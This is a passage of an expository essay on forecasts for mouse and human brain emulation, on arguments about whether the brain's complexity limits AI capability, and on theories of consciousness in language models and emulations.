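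Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked participants to imagine a brain perfectly preserved with chemicals and deep cold. The median participant gave a 40 percent chance that researchers could in theory build an emulation with the original's memories if they had recordings only from other animals of the same species. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62 percent. The median was 41 percent on the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from the preserved brain, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent.

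The 62 percent estimate is hard to reconcile with the dates. Someone who thinks there is only a 62 percent chance that emulation is possible, even with a complete structural map and recordings from the same animal, should not be 90 percent confident that an emulation will exist by 2095. The medians for the two questions may reflect different people, or participants may have assumed that emulation is possible when they gave their dates. If they did assume this, the chance of a mouse emulation by 2065 would be nearer 0.62 × 50 percent, or 31 percent.

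### Earlier dates for easier targets

A wiring map of the mouse brain should come well before an emulation that meets the survey's definition. Researchers estimate that the map will take another 10 to 15 years, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. Schons thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and AI proofreading. Asimov Press reports that E11 Bio has the same target once its tools are complete.

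That budget comes to about $1.40 per neuron, whereas Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000. Elsewhere in the same essay, he more cautiously estimates the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which still assumes that software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

In 2024, Jun Igarashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, extended trends in computing, connectomics, cell classification and neural recording to estimate that a cell-level simulation of the whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034. Such a simulation would not have to behave like a real mouse. The Fugaku model, which appeared in 2025, already covers the cortex at the level of cells, though with wiring generated by rules.

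A model that meets only the criteria for a minimal brain emulation could follow soon after an accurate map of a mouse brain. Shiu and colleagues published their fly model in the same month as FlyWire's map of the whole fly brain, because they needed little beyond the wiring and the chemical each neuron probably releases. Programmers could quickly try the same approach on a mouse map, but the resulting model would not learn and would probably behave very differently from a mouse.

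Schons's forecasts are for a more complete model. He expects a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval fish in three to eight years if funders spend about $100 million on it. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse emulation could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. For comparison, the project that recorded and is now mapping one larval zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

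Zanichelli and colleagues give similar budgets and also expect emulations of animals with under a million neurons to be possible within the decade. The Allen Institute repeated the three-to-eight-year estimate in May 2026, but it was describing the same report, which its researcher Anton Arkhipov helped write, so this is not independent support.

Even if a mouse emulation took Schons's extra ten years, it would be finished in the 2040s, whereas the median neuroscientist in the survey saw only a 10 percent chance of one by 2045. The forecasts differ partly because Schons assumes the money will be available, while the survey's participants had to allow for the possibility that it won't be. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, and therefore to have no individual's memories or personality. Such an emulation could be very useful to scientists and still not meet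 the survey's definition, which requires the copy to behave like the animal it came from.

### Eon's two-year plan

The earliest date for emulating a mouse brain comes from Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to do it within two years, or by about March 2028. Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, described the goal as simulating the mouse's entire connectome, which is less demanding than emulating its brain. Neither Andregg's announcement of the fly nor the company's technical account two days later gave a date for the mouse.

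Eon's scanning speed is the clearest reason for doubt. Eon Systems claims in *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, apparently a draft of its website, that it has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, at a rate of one cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, the rest of a mouse brain would take more than 36 years. Eon says it is speeding up, but to finish in two years it would have to scan 18 times as fast on average. It would then have to trace and proofread 70 million neurons, which nobody has done for even 1 percent of a mouse brain.

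A finished map would still leave most of the neurons' properties unknown. Eon Systems acknowledged that its fly model largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. It said that reproducing a broad range of behaviour would probably require more recordings, additional learning and a more detailed connection to the body. All of these would be harder to supply for a mouse.

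Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who maps insect brains and hopes people will eventually be able to upload their minds, responded to Eon's video on X in March 2026. He thought that a true upload of even a fruit fly was years to decades away, and that mapping a mouse brain's wiring alone would probably take a decade or more. His main reason was that understanding of how neurons and synapses behave is advancing much more slowly than mapping.

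The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that computers could never fully simulate the human connectome, because experience constantly reshapes its synapses. This is a good objection to running a fixed map, as Eon does with the fly, but it does not rule out emulation. A program can also change its connections if someone knows the rules by which synapses change, though nobody yet knows enough of those rules for a mouse.

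There is little sign of progress towards the 2028 date. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), Nexithon Technologies' December article about Eon's work, still describes the fly and its inability to form memories.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project, said at a TED conference in July 2009 that his team could build a human brain in ten years. The European Union later spent about €600 million on the Human Brain Project, which Markram helped found. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its aims and management in 2014, and Markram lost control of it the following year. The project ended in 2023 without a working model of a human brain.

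By the loosest standard, the number of neurons, Markram's prediction was only a few years off, because Lu and colleagues presented a network with 86 billion neurons in 2023, although its wiring came from brain scans. If Markram meant a model that works as a brain does, his prediction failed. David Dalrymple's prediction that the worm would be solved by 2020 also failed, even though the worm's wiring map was 25 years old when he made the prediction.

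More cautious forecasters have not yet been proved wrong, but most of their dates are still far away. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation "should be possible before mid-century". In 2019 Randal Koene, chairman of the Carboncopies Foundation, told Tech Brew that he would be "astonished" if scientists had even a simple upload of a mouse within 20 years (by 2039). He would be equally astonished if nobody emulated a human brain within a century.

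The most explicit of the older forecasts is for humans. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the arrival date as the latest of three others:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The three dates on the right are when a project can afford enough computing power, when it can scan a brain in enough detail, and when neuroscientists can turn the scan into a working model. If they are 2050, 2041 and 2062, emulation becomes possible in 2062, the latest of the three, and better scanners would not make it happen sooner.

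Nobody knows the three dates, so Sandberg had a computer draw them at random 100,000 times. He assumed, for example, that serious work on scanning would start within the next 30 years and then take around ten years, and that a project could spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, a quarter reached it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 percent reached it before 2040.

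In a fifth of the runs, computers never became powerful enough. Including those runs, the chance of emulating a human brain by 2064 is about 40 percent. Sandberg warned that the result depended largely on his own guesses, and his appendix supports this. When he used an older set of data on computing speeds, emulation never arrived in 51 percent of runs, although the median date in the rest was earlier, at 2059.

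Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of Sandberg's successful runs, and neuroscience was the last in 35 percent. Zanichelli and colleagues now think a lack of experimental data is a greater barrier than hardware, which is closer to the runs where neuroscience came last. If neuroscience does come last, the date will be harder to predict. Sandberg pointed out that if computing power came last, there would be plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would already work while a human brain was still too large to run. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after a long period of no apparent progress.

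The record is good reason to distrust short deadlines from people who are trying to build a brain model themselves. It is much weaker evidence about whether 2065 is a reasonable guess, because nobody has yet been able to test a forecast of that kind. The table lists the forecasts.

| Forecaster | Made in | Target | What would count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Human | Behaves essentially as the original | Possible before 2050 |
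| Markram | 2009 | Human | Not clearly defined | 2019 |
| Dalrymple | 2011 | Worm | Working simulation | By 2020 |
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human | One-to-one model of brain function | 50% by 2064, if ever |
| Koene | 2019 | Mouse | Simple upload | Not before 2039 |
| Koene | 2019 | Human | Emulation | By about 2119 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (survey median) | 2024 | Worm | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | 50% by 2045 |
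| Same survey | 2024 | Mouse | Same | 50% by 2065 |
| Same survey | 2024 | Human | Same | 50% by 2125 |
| Igarashi | 2024 | Mouse | Cell-level simulation | About 2034 |
| McGovern Institute | 2024 or later | Mouse | Wiring map | In 10–15 years |
| Schons | 2026 | Mouse | Wiring map | In about 5 years, if funded |
| Schons | 2026 | Fly or larval fish | Accurate, well-validated emulation | In 3–8 years, if funded |
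| Schons | 2026 | Mouse | Convincing generic emulation | 2030s, or ten years later |
| Schons | 2026 | Human | Convincing generic emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Hayworth | 2026 | Mouse | Wiring map | In a decade or more |
| Eon, as The Decoder reported | 2026 | Mouse | Emulation, not clearly defined | By about 2028 |

### How AI could change the dates

AI can help most with the wiring map. According to estimates E11 Bio adapted from Wellcome, a map would take 14 to 22 years if the steps are done one after another, including 7 to 15 years of proofreading. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold speed-up of proofreading held across a whole brain, that step would take one or two months, and the total would fall to about 7 years.

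So an 84-fold improvement in the slowest step would make the whole project only two or three times as fast. Imaging would then take the most time, and the simplest way to shorten it is to buy more microscopes. The survey's participants answered before Google presented PATHFINDER in 2025, so some might now expect a map sooner.

Once the data exist, AI can also write simulation software, search for neuron settings that match recordings and suggest which experiment would best distinguish between two models. Choosing better experiments could save years, because researchers would need to run fewer.

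Schons nevertheless doubts that such gains would multiply across the whole process. It has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry and physics. Living animals add further delays. A mouse takes about three weeks to be born and another six to eight to mature, so breeding animals with a new combination of genes can take many months. An experiment on how synapses change over two weeks of learning takes at least two weeks, however quickly a computer analyses the results.

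Suppose researchers need ten rounds of experiments, one after another. If each round takes six months of work with animals and three months of analysis, the series takes seven and a half years. An AI system that did the analysis instantly would reduce this to five years. Laboratories can run many experiments in parallel, but not these, because they need the results of each round to design the next.

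AI would make a larger difference if it could replace some of the recordings from living animals by predicting what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Schons thinks a series of studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data this requires. If a few molecular labels are enough, a generic mouse emulation in the 2030s becomes much more plausible. If hundreds are required for each neuron, as he thinks possible, even very capable AI could not make these predictions until laboratories developed ways to measure them across a whole brain.

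## Does the gap between AI and brains limit what AI can do or be?

Mouse brain emulation is probably decades away, but this would put human-level AI at least as far off only if an intelligent machine had to copy a brain. The leading AI systems don't copy one, so people who infer that human-level AI is that distant need a separate argument that these systems will stop short of human abilities.

### The argument from the mouse

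In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

- Nobody can build a working copy of a mouse brain.
- A human brain is far more complicated than a mouse brain.
- A machine with human-level intelligence would have to copy a human brain, or at least work in the same way.
- Human-level machines are therefore a long way off.

The claims about mouse and human brains are true, but the claim about what a machine would need has little support. Most of the obstacles to emulating a mouse brain are measurement problems, which arise because researchers want to match an existing brain. AI developers instead need a design and training data that produce useful results, which is difficult for different reasons. *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* argues that devices would need new computing paradigms to replicate people, but a machine could equal people at many tasks without replicating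 them.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later the Allen Institute, made a more careful argument with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in 2011. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises it, human-level AI requires software, which must come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They expected a "complexity brake", in which each discovery about the brain reveals further complications. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared the brain to a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.

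Their doubts about duplicating brains have held up well. A wiring map has not been enough to emulate even a worm. But their conclusion also depended on AI research staying slow, and AI Impacts noted that they gave too little evidence about the speed of that research to support a date. Fifteen years later, creating something from scratch has gone much further than the other two approaches.

### Aeroplanes and complicated brains

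The usual reply to the argument from the mouse is that aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who points out that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Powered flight was close even though all of this was true. Kokotajlo collected data on engines and found that flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He concluded that the Wright brothers' insights determined who flew first but had little bearing on the decade in which it happened.

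Kokotajlo then asks what brains would look like if human-level AI were easy to build and needed only a simple network ten times as large as a brain. He thinks they would look the same as they do now. A brain ten times as large would use ten times as much energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators more time to attack. Evolution would therefore favour complicated brains that need fewer neurons and less experience, even if engineers could do without the complexity.

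If he is right, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about the difficulty of AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is easy in this sense. Suppose also that brains would be complicated in 95 percent of cases where AI is easy and in all cases where it is hard. Learning that brains are complicated lowers the chance that AI is easy to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.49

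or 49 percent.

Some differences could still matter. Kokotajlo says that a sceptic must show both that AI needs the missing property and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. He sketches such an argument about the ability to learn from few examples. Someone who runs a company cannot practise on millions of companies first, and AI systems still need far more training data than people do. He was not persuaded, because in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft needed the energy efficiency of birds. But he also calls the history of flight weak evidence, since it is only one example.

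An article in The Conversation objects that nobody had previously expected a computer model of a natural phenomenon to be indistinguishable from the original. A simulated fire does not burn anything. But this comparison is misleading when applied to AI's abilities, because much of what thinking produces is information. A program that works out 17 × 23 has really multiplied the numbers, and a correct proof is still a proof if a program found it.

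### Complicated mechanisms with simple functions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that a brain circuit's mechanism can be almost impossible to explain even when its useful function is simple. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.)

One of his examples is an electronic circuit from 1996, which Adrian Thompson designed on a reconfigurable chip using a process modelled on evolution. The circuit distinguished two tones with 37 logic gates, but it used the hardware in such odd ways that it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. An engineer would have to understand those oddities to copy the circuit exactly, but could write a short program just to distinguish two tones.

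For example, after decades of work, neuroscientists still cannot fully explain how the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters produces its rhythm. Byrnes points out that a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

He is most confident about the neocortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform system for learning and prediction, and less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks produce instincts. A single instinct might help in 500 kinds of situation and do harm in 499 others, with no simple explanation of why it exists. He suggests that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a tiny worm. If so, building a machine that does everything a mouse does could be harder than building one that does much of a scientist's work.

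Byrnes calls part of this a "gut feeling", and nobody has shown that every useful function of the neocortex is simple. He also expected developers to reach human-level AI by borrowing the brain's algorithms, whereas the leading systems grew out of language models. But his broader claim has held up, since language models can now hold conversations and write working code even though nobody has emulated a mouse, or even a worm.

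### The embodied Turing test

A mouse can build a nest out of whatever it finds, look for food in an unfamiliar field and raise its young, but no robot can do all of this. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, argue that AI research has paid too little attention to such abilities, which evolution has refined for more than 500 million years. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and said it works only because older skills support it. They infer that most of the work of building human-level AI would be matching an animal's perception and movement.

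Researchers have proposed an embodied Turing test to measure progress. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In this version, a robot or virtual animal passes if its behaviour can't be told apart from that of the living species. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with simpler animals, such as worms and flies, and work up to primates. A perfect mouse emulation with an accurate body would pass, but so would a machine that worked entirely differently inside but behaved the same way, so the test does not require emulation.

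Zador and colleagues wrote that no machine could walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, set it up and play. By late 2026, AI systems could do some tasks of this kind. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. They practised each task five times, then tried it in ten new scenes, carrying over only their own notes and code. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts at ten tasks. It succeeded in all ten attempts at playing a toy piano, at adding on an abacus and at fitting parts to carts on a conveyor.

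Household work was much harder than walking. All the models reached the goal every time in the walking task, but together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts. None got a piece of laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

Real robots have made progress with chores too. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in tests by the company Figure, humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in, completing 56 percent of the trials. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), gives the count as 237 out of 420. Robots with the same task training, but without earlier training on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, completed only 9 percent.

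A 56 percent success rate in an unfamiliar home is impressive, but it is too low for a housekeeper. If each chore succeeds independently at that rate, a robot will complete three in a row only 18 percent of the time. Figure says that general humanoid robotics is not solved, and Salvador notes that its rival 1X offers remote human supervision for harder tasks. Robots do better at fixed jobs. At a BMW factory, Figure's earlier model moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or around 72 an hour.

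Companies are nevertheless selling humanoids quickly, though sales figures don't measure how well the robots work without help. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics, 2026) cites an estimate that 16,500 were shipped in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that hopes to use them for a home cleaning service.

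Zador and colleagues were therefore right that physical skill is hard for machines, and this difficulty still limits what AI can do. Their claim about intelligence in general looks weaker. They expected human abilities to follow once machines could match animals, but language models learned to write working code before machines could reliably load a dishwasher. Zador and colleagues also reported growing doubts that larger versions of existing methods would be enough. Figure's improvement came from more data rather than a new discovery about the brain, though it is too early to know how far that approach will go.

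### Forecasts based on the brain's computation

Some forecasters accept that AI need not copy a brain but still use the brain to estimate how much computation AI requires. In the best-known attempt, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

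Cotra used several biological anchors, or estimates of the necessary training computation that start from biology. One takes Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and multiplies it by about 32 years of life:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Another counts the computation of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. At 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the animals alive at a typical time, this comes to

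10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra gave about two-thirds of the weight to estimates between these. For those estimates, she assumed an artificial network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and used trends in machine learning to predict how much training it would need. She then projected better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

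The choice of anchor matters a lot. The evolution anchor is 17 factors of ten above the lifetime anchor, so if the computation a developer can afford grew tenfold every two years, going from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor would take 34 years.

Yudkowsky also objected that similar forecasts had already failed. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and expected computers to match human intelligence by about 2010. The fastest computers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody had the right software. How much computation AI needs depends on the algorithms available, and we can learn little from the brain about when better ones will appear. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the anchors as a way to roughly bound the date, not pinpoint it.

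In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to an earlier date, 2040. That year, Google trained PaLM, a language model, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 times the anchor. Neither model transformed the economy, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough by itself. But AI has become far more capable in the few years since 2022, which fits the lifetime anchor better than the evolution anchor and makes 2050 look late.

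Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do, rather than from estimates of the brain's computation. In March 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks the models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, measured by how long the tasks took skilled people. Forecasts based on this trend may also be wrong.

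### Consciousness in language models and emulations

An AI system could prove theorems without being conscious, that is, without having experiences such as pain or the sight of red. Similarity to a brain may matter more for consciousness than for ability. The table shows what three views imply, assuming that real mice are conscious.

| View | Language model | Perfect mouse emulation |
|---|---|---|
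| Functionalism | Conscious only if it has the right organisation | Conscious, if it copies the right functions |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a whole on ordinary chips | Not conscious as a whole on ordinary chips |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Very unlikely to be conscious | Very unlikely to be conscious |

The emulated mouse would pull its paw away from a hot surface on all three views, so its behaviour cannot show which is right.

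#### Functionalism and gradual replacement

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury, causes distress and makes an animal protect itself. On this view, a computer could be in pain if some state inside it played the same role.

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of this idea with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the person has no experiences once every neuron has been replaced, their experiences must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

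David Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that function the same way. If the person's conscious experiences vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between full consciousness and none. If they faded gradually, someone halfway through would have only faint experiences while sincerely reporting vivid ones, although nothing was wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that the experiences would most likely remain.

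People can be badly wrong about their own experience. After certain brain injuries, some people who are blind insist they can see. Chalmers replied that their thinking is also impaired, whereas the person in the thought experiment, whose neurons are replaced with chips, thinks normally. Critics also dispute the assumption that a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does.

If the argument works, it supports the view that a detailed enough mouse emulation would be conscious. It does not extend to language models, because nobody could turn a brain into Llama by replacing each neuron with an equivalent part. Functionalists have to ask whether a language model has the organisation that consciousness requires, and they disagree about what that is. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10 percent, partly because they lacked the feedback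 loops that some theories require.

#### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that consciousness is a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole. Φ (phi) measures roughly how much of that power the system would lose if it were split where the loss is smallest. If two units each copy the other's last state, cutting the connections between them stops the copying, so Φ is above zero. If each unit copies only its own last state, separating them changes nothing, so Φ is zero.

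Φ depends on the hardware, not on what a program represents. The transistors in an ordinary processor form many small groups with limited feedback, whether the processor is simulating a mouse brain or running a spreadsheet. Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues gave an example in which a simple computer perfectly simulated a network of four units. The network had a high Φ as a whole, but the computer divided into small parts with low Φ. By the same reasoning, a perfect mouse emulation on ordinary chips would not have the mouse's consciousness. It might if it ran on a neuromorphic computer whose physical connections resembled those of the brain.

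The theory is highly controversial. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that it implies a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person. Tononi accepted this conclusion, which many critics consider absurd. It is also impossible to calculate Φ exactly for a real brain, because even a worm's 300 neurons can be divided in two in about 10⁹⁰ ways.

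Others reject or want to change the link between consciousness and complexity that attracts many people to the theory. Veit (2022), in *Consciousness, complexity, and evolution*, proposes an evolutionary notion of complexity instead of one that applies equally to living and non-living things. According to Closer to Truth, the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that consciousness may not need a complex brain. Schleisman and Levin, in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, question the assumption that consciousness emerges from complex matter. If they are right, the difference in complexity between an AI system and a brain is weak evidence that the system lacks consciousness.

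#### Seth's case for living tissue

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. In his account, brains constantly predict the state of the body to keep it within the limits of survival, and experiences such as hunger and fear are part of this regulation. The regulation extends to the chemistry inside each cell.

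Seth also doubts that anyone can separate the brain's "software" from its "hardware". A neuron's activity alters its structure and chemistry, which alter its later activity. Some neurons may spike partly to limit harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A chip that replaced such a neuron perfectly might need something like a metabolism too, so the perfect replacement that Chalmers's thought experiment assumes may be impossible. Seth thinks that adding detail to a brain simulation makes it no more likely to be conscious, just as adding detail to a storm simulation makes it no more likely to be wet.

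A functionalist can answer that an emulation could include metabolism wherever it affects what neurons do. Any part left out would then make no difference to the mouse's behaviour, and it is hard to see how scientists could find out that consciousness depended on it. The storm comparison also assumes what Seth needs to prove, because a computed version of consciousness could be real if consciousness is more like multiplication than like wetness.

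Others think machines could share the need to stay alive. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that would have soft, easily damaged bodies and would have to regulate their own condition. They suggested that such robots might develop something like feelings. Unlike a language model, which has no body, or an emulated mouse, which has only a virtual one, these robots would have real bodies to protect. But those bodies would not be made of living cells, which Seth thinks may be what matters.
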